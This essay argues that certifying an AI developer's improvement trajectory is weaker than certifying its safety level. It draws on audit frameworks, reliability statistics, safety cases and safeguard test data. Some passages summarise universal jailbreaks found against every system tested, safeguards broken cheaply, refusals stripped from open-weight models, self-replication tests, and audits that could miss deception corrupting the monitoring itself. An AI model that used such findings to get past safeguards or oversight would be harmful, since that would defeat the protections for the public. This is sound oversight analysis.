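# Certifying an AI developer's improvement trajectory rather than its current safety level

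## What a safety certificate claims

A safety certificate is a written statement that a product, process or organisation meets a stated requirement. Certificates are common outside AI. A parts supplier, for example, may show its customers an ISO 9001 certificate as evidence of how it manages quality. Normally the requirement is fixed and the holder has met it, but a certifier could also attest that an organisation is safer than it was a year ago and still improving. Such a certificate is awkward for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Their systems grow more capable each year, so a developer can work hard on its safeguards and still pose more risk than anyone should accept.

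### Who writes, who checks and who pays

Certification usually starts from a standard. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) uses the definition in the British standard for writing standards: a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, with rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Following a standard is voluntary unless a regulation or, in practice, a customer's contract requires it. British electricians work to a particular wiring standard because that is the most widely accepted way to show that they have complied with the law.

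*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to establish whether the claims are accurate or whether the organisation meets applicable standards. An audit may lead to certification, which ISO, the international standards organisation, defines as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Accreditation is a check on the certifiers by an accreditation body, usually the national one.

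ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. A company that wants an ISO 9001 certificate applies to a certification body, which assesses it and decides whether to grant one. ISO's *How to become a certification body* recommends that these bodies follow another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, but treats accreditation as optional. An unaccredited certifier is not necessarily a bad one, but it lacks that independent check. Assessment and certification can also be done by separate organizations. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) imagine a government agency that certifies an AI system based on a consulting firm's assessment. A developer can also certify itself, but this creates a conflict of interest.

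The organisation being audited often chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Banning fees that depend on the result only partly solves the problem, since an auditor may still suspect that next year's contract depends on it. Other professions start to worry about a firm's independence once a single client supplies 10% or 15% of its annual fees. There are so few frontier AI developers (those whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best) that a specialist audit firm might struggle to keep each client's share below that threshold.

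### The parts of a certificate

Any certificate has five parts: an object, a criterion, evidence, a degree of confidence and a period of validity. In a sample finding from Brundage and colleagues, auditors tested a system for three weeks through an API (the interface by which outside software reaches a model) and saw no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The object is that one system, the criterion is that it should not reliably help with such attacks, and the evidence is three weeks of tests from outside. Confidence is limited because three weeks is short and auditors working at this depth take much of what the developer tells them on trust. The finding has no period of validity, so someone reading it a year later could not tell whether it still held.

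The object of a certificate can be a product, a process, a person or a whole organisation, and readers easily confuse them. A developer may have a well-behaved public chatbot and also run research models, custom versions for particular customers, and internal tools with much broader permissions. Anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) gets the model without the public product's safeguards, so a clean audit of the product offers little assurance if the weights are poorly secured. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of confusion an abstraction error, and it is their main reason for wanting auditors to examine the company as a whole.

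Cihon and colleagues want assessors to gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's paperwork. Outsiders cannot see some of what matters, such as how thoroughly a company tested a system before release. The criterion is a bigger problem. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted set of criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. The criterion is also what distinguishes a certificate of improvement from an ordinary one.

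### A safe developer and an improving one

A developer's safety level is how much risk its systems and practices pose at a given time, judged against a fixed standard. Its trajectory is the direction and rate of change in its safety practices or results.

Suppose someone could put risk on a single scale, which nobody can do at present. Lower numbers are safer, and the required standard is 10 or less. Developer A has scored 2 for three years running. Developer B scored 80 two years ago, 40 last year and 20 this year.

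A certifier of safety levels would certify that A poses less risk than the standard allows, and would reject B. A certifier of trajectories would reject A because it had not improved, and would certify that B has halved its risk in each of the past two years. Both certificates would be true, but a customer who relied on the trajectory certificate would choose B, which poses ten times as much risk as A.

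If B's score keeps halving, B will meet the standard in a year and match A in a little over three. That matters to someone planning ahead, but it doesn't protect the people exposed in the meantime. Over this year and the next two, B's scores add up to 35 (20, 10 and 5), while A's add up to 6.

A developer C that went from 800 to 400 to 200 would earn the same certificate as B. So a trajectory certificate sets no upper limit on risk unless it also states the baseline, the measurement from which improvement is counted. Given a baseline of 80 and two halvings, a reader can work out that B is now at 20. But a certificate that includes the baseline is then a statement of B's safety level, plus some history.

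A certificate of safety level also doesn't show whether a developer is getting worse. A developer that scored 3, then 6, then 9 holds the same certificate as A, but at that pace it will fail the standard next year.

Several existing practices already take account of improvement or plans for it. Maturity models rank organisations by how far their processes are defined, measured and self-correcting. ISO's management-system standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, require an organisation to keep improving the suitability, adequacy and effectiveness of the system it uses to manage quality, safety or similar concerns. In responsible scaling policies, AI developers link their models' capabilities to the safeguards they will have in place.

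### Safety, maturity and assurance

The word "level" has three easily confused uses here. A safety level describes risk. A maturity level describes the state of an organisation's processes, and a developer with very orderly processes may still release a dangerous system. An assurance level describes how sure the auditor is of her finding, whatever that finding is.

Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could, in principle, be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. After years of full access, an auditor might be all but certain that B is over the limit, while a three-week look at A might end in a favourable opinion with not much behind it. (Published findings will probably lean favourable in any case, since a developer can fix problems before the auditor publishes.)

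They propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Brundage has an interest in the idea being adopted, since he launched AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. He writes in *The Launch of AVERI*, though, that apart from pilot projects the institute is not trying to be the auditor itself. The paper gives the cost estimates below "with very high uncertainty". A safety case, in the second row, is a structured, evidence-based argument that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use.

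| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several versions of one system; some internal documents; a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; safety cases, sample logs and decision records; interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
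| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several separate teams | Evasion methods nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

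The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and says the developers with the most advanced systems should reach AAL-2 soon. It also describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. In its survey of the field as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. They tested systems once and did not retest them after the developer made changes, they looked mostly at models and seldom at the organisation, and they worked under confidential contracts written case by case. The paper lists a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, as among the first work to reach even AAL-1. METR reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models.

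Some obstacles to AAL-3 and AAL-4 are technical. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor has to track what the developer's chips were doing and check that against what the company has declared, which is hard to do well. The auditor also has to look inside valuable models without creating a new way for them to leak. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out secure hardware for this purpose, but only on small, non-production systems. AAL-4 would add physical tests of hardware samples for tampering.

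The rest is organisational. AAL-3 calls for several accredited auditors, engaged for years and paid by someone other than the developer, and Brundage and colleagues were still proposing a programme to accredit them. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027. The AAL-3 and AAL-4 dates assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

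### Findings that expire

Even if the auditor was sure of the conclusion, the system may have changed since the audit. A developer can change the risk without changing the underlying model, by rewriting its standing instructions, relaxing a filter or connecting a new tool. Brundage and colleagues think a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also evolving faster than the techniques for evaluating them.

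*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors list the conditions on which each finding depends (the model version, the safety settings and how users reach the system) and state in advance what kind of change would reopen the finding. If such a change occurs, the certificate drops in status until someone has reviewed it. Auditors examine slow-changing areas such as governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year. A new release, a major training run or a serious incident triggers its own review, and automated monitoring covers day-to-day behaviour. One weakness of this scheme is that auditors have not agreed how large a change in capability must be to reopen a finding.

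Expiry is less straightforward for a trajectory certificate. It will always be true that B halved its risk between two dates, but the reader wants a reason to think B will keep halving it. That depends on assumptions about B's budget, its staff and the kind of model it builds next. A certifier would have to write down those assumptions just as carefully, and withdraw the certificate when they failed.

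### What AI developers face at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no body appears to certify AI developers on improvement alone. The oversight taking shape in the United States mostly consists of checking developers against requirements, many of which they write themselves.

Under a White House accord of September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The closest thing in the accord to a trajectory is a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls, which the companies are to announce by the end of December. They are also to have minimum internal standards for those controls a month later.

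Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not settle who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means. She runs a firm that sells such assessments, but her objection is sound, because two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. She also mentions AIUC-1, a certification that involves retesting AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) every quarter. These tests cover a product rather than its developer's record, and repeating them often helps keep the evidence current.

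Other schemes are still proposals. *The Frontier Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, is a bill in Congress that provides for licensed "independent verification organizations". *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies want a body modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator.

An Illinois statute requires large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor must report whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which are the developer's own documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor must also recommend how the developer could improve its policies and processes for compliance. In DLA Piper's account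 of the audit duties, improvement appears only in these recommendations, and the developer doesn't have to demonstrate it.

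## The argument for certifying improvement

The case for certifying trajectories starts from a doubt about the alternative. If nobody can work out how much risk an advanced AI system poses, a certificate of its safety level is little more than a guess, and a certifier would do better to attest something she can see. Put as strongly as possible, the argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can establish the absolute safety level of an advanced AI system with useful confidence.
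2. A certifier can observe improvement.
3. An organisation that has improved will go on improving.
4. Continued improvement will keep risk acceptable.

The second premise holds only if a change in a developer's practices or results stands out from measurement noise and reflects a real change in risk. The third holds only if the causes of past gains, such as a generous budget or a kind of model the staff understood well, persist. The fourth holds only if the developer starts from a tolerable level of risk and its safeguards improve at least as fast as the hazard grows.

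The first premise does most of the persuading. If certifiers could measure safety levels well, few people would settle for the other three.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a tester runs a system n times, each run independent of the others, and sees no failures. The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p for which a clean record would still have at least a 5% chance. The solution is p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

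Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety staff use it to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30 but warns readers to first ask how hard the researchers looked for side effects. For example, a trial that never measured liver function will report no liver damage.

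By this rule, 3,000 clean trials show only that a system fails less than 0.1% of the time. Showing that it fails less than one time in a million takes 3 million clean trials. At that rate, a model that answered a billion prompts a day would still fail a thousand times a day, which would be tolerable for misspelled names but not for helping someone build a weapon.

Aviation engineers met this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test software to a similar standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure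 on a ten-hour flight. With one copy on test, the first failure would take over 1.1 million years to appear on average. Testing ten copies, about as many as budgets usually allowed, would reduce that to 114,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies would still take 114 years, and a single failure would be weak evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a clean run. If she starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure, she should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. She would have to watch a billion failure-free hours to give even odds on another billion. A tester who starts with a high opinion of the software can do better, but then most of her confidence comes from that opinion. In one of their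 examples, someone who wants to be confident of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, must already expect the software to run for a million before she starts testing.

The developer's record might justify that opinion. Suppose a method of building software has succeeded in all n projects that used it. Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance of success in the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2), again starting from no opinion. Nine successes out of nine give about 91%, well below what a safety-critical product needs. The formula also assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good measure of similarity for software. The assumption looks worse for AI developers, since each new model is supposed to do things that the last one couldn't.

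Theory could also supply the missing confidence, as it does for cars. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) notes that engineers expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at any lower speed, because they understand what causes the damage. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI models. A model that refuses a blunt request for dangerous instructions may comply when someone puts the same request in a story. Littlewood and Strigini had already noticed this problem in ordinary software, which tends to fail on unusual combinations of events rather than under high levels of a measurable stress.

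This premise is weaker for chatbots than for the control software Butler and Finelli were writing about, which takes in ten or more inputs a second. By their arithmetic, a system with one input a day could meet the same standard after about 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A chatbot is closer to that case, since a developer can run huge numbers of prompts in parallel. The slow part is judging whether each answer was acceptable, and the prompts also have to resemble what users will type. That is hardest to arrange for attackers, because they keep trying prompts until one works instead of sending a random sample.

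Premise 1 seems right about very rare, very harmful failures and about attacks that nobody has thought to try. It is wrong about failures that occur once in a hundred or once in a thousand uses, because a competent tester can measure those with several thousand trials.

### Whether a falling failure rate is easier to see

Even where premise 1 is right, it doesn't favour trajectories, because a fall in a very rare failure rate is just as hard to observe as the rate itself. Suppose a developer halves a failure rate from two in a million to one in a million, and a tester runs 3 million trials of each version. On average she will see six failures in the first version and three in the second, but chance variation means that about one time in five the second count will be no lower than the first. To have an 80% chance of showing the improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance,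 she would need more than 20 million trials of each version. If both versions pass the same number of trials without a failure, she has the same upper bound on the failure rate for each and no evidence of improvement.

When failures are common enough for a certifier to see that their number is falling, she can also count how many remain and might as well report that number.

A more hopeful idea is to treat improvement itself as evidence. Software engineers have tried this with reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the failure rate as programmers remove bugs and extend it to predict the failure rate of later versions. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment. In the first program, 98% of inputs still caused a failure after programmers had removed one bug, but fewer than 0.08% did after they had removed six. This thousandfold improvement is an excellent trajectory,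 and if the curve held, the program would meet the aircraft standard after programmers had removed 23 bugs. But finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first and get fixed first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them gains less. In data from one command-and-control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the expected wait. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

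A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large systems with a long history of repairs, the next fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to increase it. This is also a problem for premise 3, since those systems had improved for years before they stopped improving.

A defender of trajectory certificates can still retreat from results to practices. A certifier doesn't need millions of trials to see that a developer now tests for hazards it used to ignore, or that it investigates incidents it once left alone. Civil aviation took a similar route. Its guidelines for software set no numerical limit on errors, because the available methods could not support one, and instead gave guidance on good practice and documentation. (They did not ask for improvement, only for the practices.)

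Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed. They discussed another option, which is to design the whole system to rely less on the software. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants, designers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate protective systems had to provide the rest of the required safety.

### When regulators require good management

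Certifying practices has a stronger theoretical basis than the aviation precedent alone would suggest. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three points at which a regulator can step in. Technology-based regulation tells firms which equipment or methods to use. Performance-based regulation sets a result, such as a limit on emissions, and lets firms decide how to reach it. Management-based regulation requires firms to study their own hazards and plan how to control them.

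A regulator that requires a particular result must be able to measure it at a reasonable cost. If it prescribes equipment instead, it needs firms that are fairly similar and technology that changes little. When results are hard to measure and firms differ widely or change quickly, both approaches work badly, and Coglianese and Lazer think the case for regulating management is strongest.

Their best example is food safety. American meat inspectors used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff", which does not detect bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but the results may arrive after the meat has left the plant. Plants also differ too much for one set of equipment rules to suit them all. So in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring each meat and poultry plant to find the points in its process where it could control contamination, set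 limits for them, monitor them and correct any lapse. This system is called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP).

The approach has the people who know most about the process do the analysis. It can also make a firm look for problems it would not otherwise have paid to find, some of which are cheap to fix. But a firm has little reason to carry out an expensive plan that mainly benefits other people. Coglianese and Lazer argue that unless the firm's interests largely match the public's, the regulator has to check both the planning and what the firm does afterwards. A Massachusetts law required firms to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals but did not require them to follow the plans.

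AI appears to fit the theory well. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI tools have too many uses, and change too fast, for fixed rules to be the main form of control. It would have developers repeatedly plan, act, check the results and adjust. One of its cases is the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian at night in Arizona in 2018. The paper suggests that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more night-time testing. Regulators were already taking this approach by 2023, when *Regulatory Markets* described nearly all Western AI regulation, voluntary or mandatory, as management-based.

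All this is a good reason to require developers to plan and learn, but a weaker reason to certify that they are safe or will be. Coglianese and Crum write that good results are "never guaranteed", and they want outside audits because firms can produce the required documents without changing anything else. Coglianese and Lazer add that the conditions that make results hard to measure also tend to make good management hard to recognise.

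Evidence from the early years of HACCP supports both of them. In 2000 and 2001 the department reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, nearly all of which had an incomplete hazard analysis. Yet after the rules took effect, Salmonella became roughly 10% to 60% less common, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer treat this comparison cautiously because it doesn't account for other possible causes.

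The department knew that contamination had fallen because it sampled the meat. It also set limits for Salmonella and E. coli alongside the planning rules, so the best-known example of regulating management included some regulation of results. Nobody can sample an AI developer's output for catastrophes in the same way, because there will hopefully be none to count. In theory, regulators should use management-based regulation in exactly this situation, but the lack of measurable results also makes it hard to find out whether the regulation is working.

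Coglianese and Crum would have the regulator consider a developer's history. If a type of model or a training method has caused trouble before, the regulator would monitor it more often or require advance approval of the firm's plan. But nothing in their proposal lets a good record substitute for an acceptable level of risk, as a trajectory certificate would.

A regulator can also ask for both a minimum level of safety and continuous improvement. Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, distinguishes these two goals and would rather not choose between them. He favours federal fines for developers that break a specific set of safety and security standards. Private parties could then reward developers that do better, for example through lower insurance premiums. This seems to be the most sensible use of improvement in the debate, because an insurer can encourage a developer to improve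 without telling anyone that improvement is enough.

### Safety cases

The main alternative to a trajectory certificate is a safety case, which breaks one overall claim about a system's safety into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an example in which the overall claim is that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The two supporting claims are that the system would not give attackers meaningful help with conventional attacks, even with its safeguards removed, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

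This is an inability argument, which rests on the system being unable to do the harmful thing. If the system has the ability, the developer must instead argue that its controls will prevent the harm or that the system can be trusted not to cause it. Inability arguments partly avoid the problem of counting rare failures, because testers can look for the ability itself and try hard to draw it out. But they work only while the system lacks the ability, and they become harder to sustain with each more capable model.

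The problem with safety cases is deciding how much to believe them. Barrett and colleagues compare this to judging a weather forecaster, where a listener wants to know how often her forecasts of sun come true. They tried to quantify confidence in a small part of the cyber argument, which had seven components that all had to hold. To have 95% confidence in that part, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, overall confidence would be only about 70%.

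They doubt that anyone can be 99.3% sure of a judgement about how people will misuse a system, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. But the calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument fails if any one of them fails. Several separate arguments for the same claim might justify more confidence. Littlewood and Strigini studied whether a good development record and a long clean test together could justify much more confidence than either alone, and found a modest gain.

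A developer can also make a weaker claim that is easier to support, such as a stated limit on the chance of damage above a certain sum instead of "This system poses no cyber risk." Such a limit is probably also more useful to whoever has to decide about deployment. Standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues knew of none for frontier AI, so developers had to decide for themselves when they had done enough. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders whose job is to find flaws in the argument. They also experimented with using a panel of language models to estimate the probabilities, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily correct.

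Still, a safety case addresses the question that people exposed to the system care about, and it makes the doubts easy to find. Brundage suggests placing the cases for individual systems inside a larger case for the whole organisation, which would also cover outside assessment and whistleblower protection. A record of improvement could be one piece of evidence in that larger case.

The same arithmetic applies to the argument for certifying improvement. Someone who gave each of its four premises a 90% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, should be only 66% confident that all four hold. Premises 3 and 4 are also forecasts, and Barrett and colleagues thought very high confidence would be hardest to reach for forecasts.

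## How safeguards can improve while risk rises

The last of the four premises, that continued improvement will keep risk acceptable, needs an argument because a developer's safeguards can get better every year without the developer getting safer. Better safeguards would reduce risk if the amount of harm they had to stop stayed the same, but that amount grows as models become more capable and gain more users.

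### Hazard and safeguards

A simple model keeps the two changes apart. The hazard, H, is the harm to expect in a given period if no safeguards worked. The safeguard failure rate, s, is the share of that hazard which the safeguards do not stop. The risk that remains, R, is the product of the two:

R = H × s

The unit can be deaths, dollars or anything else that measures harm. If a system would cause 100 units of harm a year without safeguards, and the safeguards stop 90% of it, then s is 10% and R is 10.

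To find out whether risk is rising, divide the second year's risk by the first year's:

R₂/R₁ = (H₂/H₁) × (s₂/s₁)

Risk falls only if the right-hand side is less than 1, so s must shrink by a larger factor than H grows. For example, if the hazard doubles, the failure rate must fall by more than half.

Now take a developer whose hazard quadruples every year while its safeguard failure rate halves, and set the acceptable limit on risk at 15.

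| Year | Hazard (H) | Safeguard failure rate (s) | Risk (R) | Highest s that keeps R within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 15% |
| 2 | 400 | 5% | 20 | 3.75% |
| 3 | 1,600 | 2.5% | 40 | 0.94% |

A certifier who asks only whether the safeguards have improved will pass this developer every year, even though it is over the limit from the second year and by the third poses four times as much risk as when it started. Nobody has cheated, and halving a failure rate every year is good work, but the risk still doubles each year because the hazard grows fourfold.

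Tracking R instead of s would remedy this, but it requires the certifier to know H, the harm that would occur without safeguards, which she can't observe while the safeguards are running. She can estimate s by attacking the safeguards and counting how often she gets through. Certifiers will therefore tend to measure s, which is improving, and leave out H, which is getting worse.

Like the software failure rates that Littlewood and Strigini studied, s will probably fall more slowly over time. If some share of attacks gets past every safeguard anyone can think of, risk will eventually grow as fast as the hazard does. Safeguards come in layers, though, and a new layer can cut s sharply. Two layers that each stop 90% of the harm would together stop 99% if they worked independently, but an attack that defeats one layer may well defeat the other.

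The model also treats all harm as one quantity, but a developer faces several hazards, each with its own failure rate. Suppose a system's biological hazard stays at 100 while better filters cut the failure rate for biological misuse from 10% to 1%. Its cyber hazard grows from 50 to 200, and the failure rate for cyber misuse stays at 20%. Biological risk falls from 10 to 1, but cyber risk rises from 10 to 40. The developer could truthfully announce a tenfold improvement in its biological safeguards even though total risk has roughly doubled, from 20 to 41.

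### When falling risk is still too high

A stricter certifier might require R itself to fall. Even this isn't enough if the harm is a catastrophe, because people have to survive every year while the risk is falling. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5% in the first year, 4% in the second and 3% in the third, each figure assuming that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all three years is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97, or about 88.5%, which leaves about an 11.5% chance of a catastrophe even though the developer got safer every year.

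Most of that danger comes early. The first two years alone account for 8.8 percentage points, which people would have avoided if the developer had held back its systems until the yearly risk fell to 3%.

Looking further ahead doesn't help as much as one might hope. If the yearly chance starts at 5% and falls by a fifth of its value each year, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 22%. If it halves each year, the chance is a little under 10%, and more than half of that falls in the first year. There are even trajectories that improve for ever and still end in disaster. If the chance is 5% in the first year, a half of 5% in the second, a third of 5% in the third and so on, it gets closer and closer to zero, but the total has no limit and a catastrophe is certain eventually. (It would take a very long time. The chance over the first century is about 23%.)

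So a risk limit has to cover a stated period, and a certifier has to count the years the developer has already spent above the limit. A yearly test that compares each result only with the previous year's meets neither requirement.

### When improvement is enough

Three conditions make a record of improvement more useful.

The first is that the level of risk is already acceptable. If R is well under the limit, further improvement is welcome but not necessary. But a growing hazard can use up that margin. The developer in the table starts with a risk of 10, a third below the limit of 15, and its risk doubles each year. If the growth is smooth, the risk passes the limit after about seven months, so an annual certificate would be wrong for its last five months.

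A stable hazard also helps, because any fall in s then reduces R by the same proportion. A slaughterhouse that handles the same number of carcasses each year, with much the same bacteria on them, will make fewer people ill if it improves its controls. A customer can therefore treat better controls as evidence of lower risk. But she can't infer from the improvement how many people fall ill now, so she also needs the current risk to be one she can accept until it falls.

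Finally, the harm may be small and reversible. A supplier that ships too many faulty brackets can replace them, refund the buyer and find out what went wrong. Its customers may reasonably prefer a supplier that is improving quickly to a slightly better one that has stopped improving, because the early faults do them little harm and they will benefit from the later improvement. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that makes mistakes in formatting invoices, but not to one that might help somebody start an epidemic, because no later improvement could make up for that failure.

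The hazard from the most capable AI systems is growing, and the harms that worry regulators most are neither small nor reversible. That leaves only the first condition, that the risk is acceptable to begin with. This is awkward because the reason for certifying improvement was that nobody could establish the level of risk.

A defender can answer that a certifier doesn't need a precise figure to know that risk is low. Sometimes it is enough to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. METR, an outside reviewer, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. This answer is good for as long as the judgement remains valid, but it relies on a judgement about the current level of risk, and the record of improvement adds little to that.

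### How long safeguards hold out

The best-known figures on safeguards come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts looked for a universal jailbreak in each, meaning an attack that gets a model to comply with a wide range of requests it should refuse. For the earlier system, they needed 10 minutes and an attack that was already public. For the later one, they had to invent a new attack, which took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

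AISI tested more than 30 frontier systems over two years, and it still found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. Once a jailbreak worked, the model gave forbidden answers about as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports both a roughly 40-fold improvement in safeguards and the finding that no system withstood every attack.

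The 40-fold figure shows how hard it is to get from a measured improvement to s, because expert hours are not a failure rate. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model, and 100 of them are willing and able to spend at least 10 minutes on a successful attack. If the time needed rises to 7 hours and only 10 of them persist, the share who succeed falls from 10% to 1%, but if 50 persist, it falls only to 5%. Those who persist are also likely to have the most harmful plans, so s may fall by less than the number of successful attackers suggests. And if one of them publishes the attack, others can copy it in minutes until the developer blocks it.

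Some of these complications favour the developer. AISI's testers were experts, and AISI expected a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack. Even when a model answers, its answer may be wrong or unusable by someone without training.

The comparison also covers two systems' safeguards against biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI did not name the systems, so the figure may not describe any single developer's progress. In other areas, some very recent systems still fell to basic, widely available attacks, and a system's safeguards were often much easier to break than in biology. This matches the biological and cyber example above, where only one of the two failure rates falls.

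Safeguards also don't improve automatically as models become more capable. AISI plotted each model's score on a standard capability test against its resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, meaning capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance). A more capable system may sometimes be easier to attack, for instance because it understands a language or code that the weaker model monitoring its conversations does not. AISI thought the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort and money a company put into them.

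More recent tests suggest that the best safeguards are now considerably harder to break. In July 2026 the AI safety organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it had tried to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It failed to break the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but broke those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. A richer or more patient attacker might still break the first two, but two out of four is better than in AISI's earlier tests, where no system's safeguards held. Because the results varied so much between developers, an industry-wide trend is also a poor guide to any one of them.

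When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any extra filters, and the developer can't repair copies already on other people's computers. The developer's next model may be better protected, but that won't reduce the risk from the old one. A record of improving safeguards is therefore no reassurance about models already in circulation.

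Open-weight models also limit what careful developers can achieve. AISI later found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Strong safeguards on a closed model still give everyone else time to prepare, but that time seems to be getting shorter.

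### How fast the hazard is growing

Nobody measures H directly. The nearest substitutes are tests of dangerous abilities, and in December 2025 AISI reported that these abilities were rising quickly. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months or faster. In tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, success rates rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% by the summer of 2025. People without scientific training who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

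None of these results measures the amount of harm. A longer cyber task isn't necessarily more damaging, and AISI noted that its self-replication tests were simplified versions of what a model would have to do in reality. Hazard also depends on how many people use a system and what they let it do, which tests of ability don't measure.

The most detailed recent evidence on pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up one company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024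 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple was near 1.3 or near 3.

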